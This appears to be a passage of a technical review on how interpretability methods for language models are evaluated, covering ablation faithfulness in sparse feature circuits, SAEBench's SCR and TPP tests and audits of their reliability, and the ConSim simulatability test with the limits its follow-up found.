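To find out whether particular features matter, researchers remove them, which in this field they call ablation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the features that Pythia-70M uses to match a verb to its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They call such a set of features, with the connections between them, a circuit. For a circuit C they compute

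faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb form. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. This is an insertion test with an ideal score of 1. They also remove the circuit and keep the rest, which is a deletion test with an ideal score of 0. Using averages rather than zeros avoids the problem with "always-on" concepts.

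Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few nodes was enough to eliminate the performance, compared with hundreds of neurons. However, Marks and colleagues count the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as nodes alongside features, and each error is a whole vector that may contain a lot of information. Without the errors from the model's main pathway, the circuits performed much worse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also disputes the advantage over neurons and argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

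A second experiment tested whether people could use the features to predict the effect of an ablation. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the subject's gender 87.4% of the time. A person then read descriptions of the features the classifier used, and the researchers ablated the features that seemed to concern gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. This is strong evidence that the descriptions were accurate, because inaccurate ones would have led the researchers to ablate the wrong features.

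### Better scores without better features

SAEBench turned that experiment into an automatic test called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It zeroes the features most associated with an unwanted signal, such as gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. A related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), trains a simple classifier for each of several classes, zeroes the features that matter most to one classifier, and checks whether the others still work.

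Karvonen and colleagues ran these and six other evaluations on more than 200 autoencoders. "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at the same time, had slightly worse loss recovered for a given L0 than the best alternatives, but they led on five of the eight evaluations in the usual range of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved the loss recovered for every type of autoencoder, but SCR got worse for most types other than Matryoshka. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), autoencoders trained to preserve the language model's output matched others on loss but did notably worse on several SAEBench evaluations, including SCR and TPP.

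Some of this evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), who also worked on SAEBench, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that the two ablation tests fail basic checks. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. With 50 features ablated, rerunning TPP on the same autoencoder with a new random seed typically changed the score by 23% of its average.

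Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with known features and added a perfect one, built from the true features. The perfect autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35. The correlation between SCR scores and how well the autoencoders had recovered the true features was 0.65 with 10 features ablated but −0.64 with 500. For TPP, the correlation was −0.03 with 10 features ablated. Chanin advises against using either test.

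These failures are in automatic benchmarks, so they don't undermine the experiment with professors and nurses, where a person chose the features and the classifier improved. But they weaken the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which led on five evaluations, including SCR and TPP. The other three were a test of editing facts, feature absorption, and sparse probing, which checks whether one or a few features can detect a concept. A larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit, although even that didn't reliably distinguish similar autoencoders.

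Korznikov and colleagues ran a check similar to the randomization check from the previous section. They trained autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8). These autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on editing facts, while normal autoencoders scored 0.72 on both. The researchers conclude that such scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

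The constraint leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 can have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. When the directions were random and completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so the editing test detected the difference. Sparse probing mostly didn't detect it. In one comparison, fixed random directions and normal training both scored 0.70, perhaps because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance.

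### Can a language model use the explanation?

Most of these tests don't involve a reader. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, added one by asking whether a language model can predict a text classifier's answers after seeing explanations of it. The language model takes the place of the participants in the human studies on images, and the test has three phases:

1. The language model, or simulator, reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
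2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some versions, the concepts behind each one.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. It gets no explanations here, since they could reveal the answers.

The score is the share of new texts for which the simulator and the classifier agree. Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator and ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers and explanations, far more than any study with people could cover, for about $7. NMF performed best overall. They also report that singular value decomposition did better than other methods on several conventional metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's output.

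ConSim can detect when an explanation describes a concept in a way that doesn't help the reader, which deletion can't. Suppose a classifier of biographies has a direction that supports "dentist". One explanation describes it with the words "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "faculty" and "scholarship". Setting the direction's coefficient to zero has the same effect in both cases, so the deletion scores are identical, but only the first description helps a reader. Deletion would also have been uninformative here because Poché and colleagues split the classifiers at the penultimate layer and used gradient times input, which always gives the best possible C-Deletion ranking when the head is linear.

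In practice, simulators use the descriptions less than this suggests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a follow-up led by the same first author, broadly reproduced the ranking of methods but found a case much like the invented one. For "dentist", the main concept from a sparse autoencoder included "D.D.S." and "teeth". The main concept from singular value decomposition included "Ph.D." and "Professor", and it counted against the class. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both methods.

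This is probably because the simulators classified the texts themselves. On several datasets they scored above 0.7 with only the task description and the class names. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To score 0.7, it must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions, presumably because the same texts were hard for both models to classify.

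Poché and colleagues had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator had to infer what each class meant. The follow-up showed that an empty explanation, which only names the class, then beat every real method. Its researchers made each class its own concept, so the explanation for "Class_0" was just "surgeon". Given the hidden name, the simulator could classify the texts itself. The researchers recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline and testing mainly on texts that the classifier gets wrong, where the true answer doesn't help predict the classifier's output.
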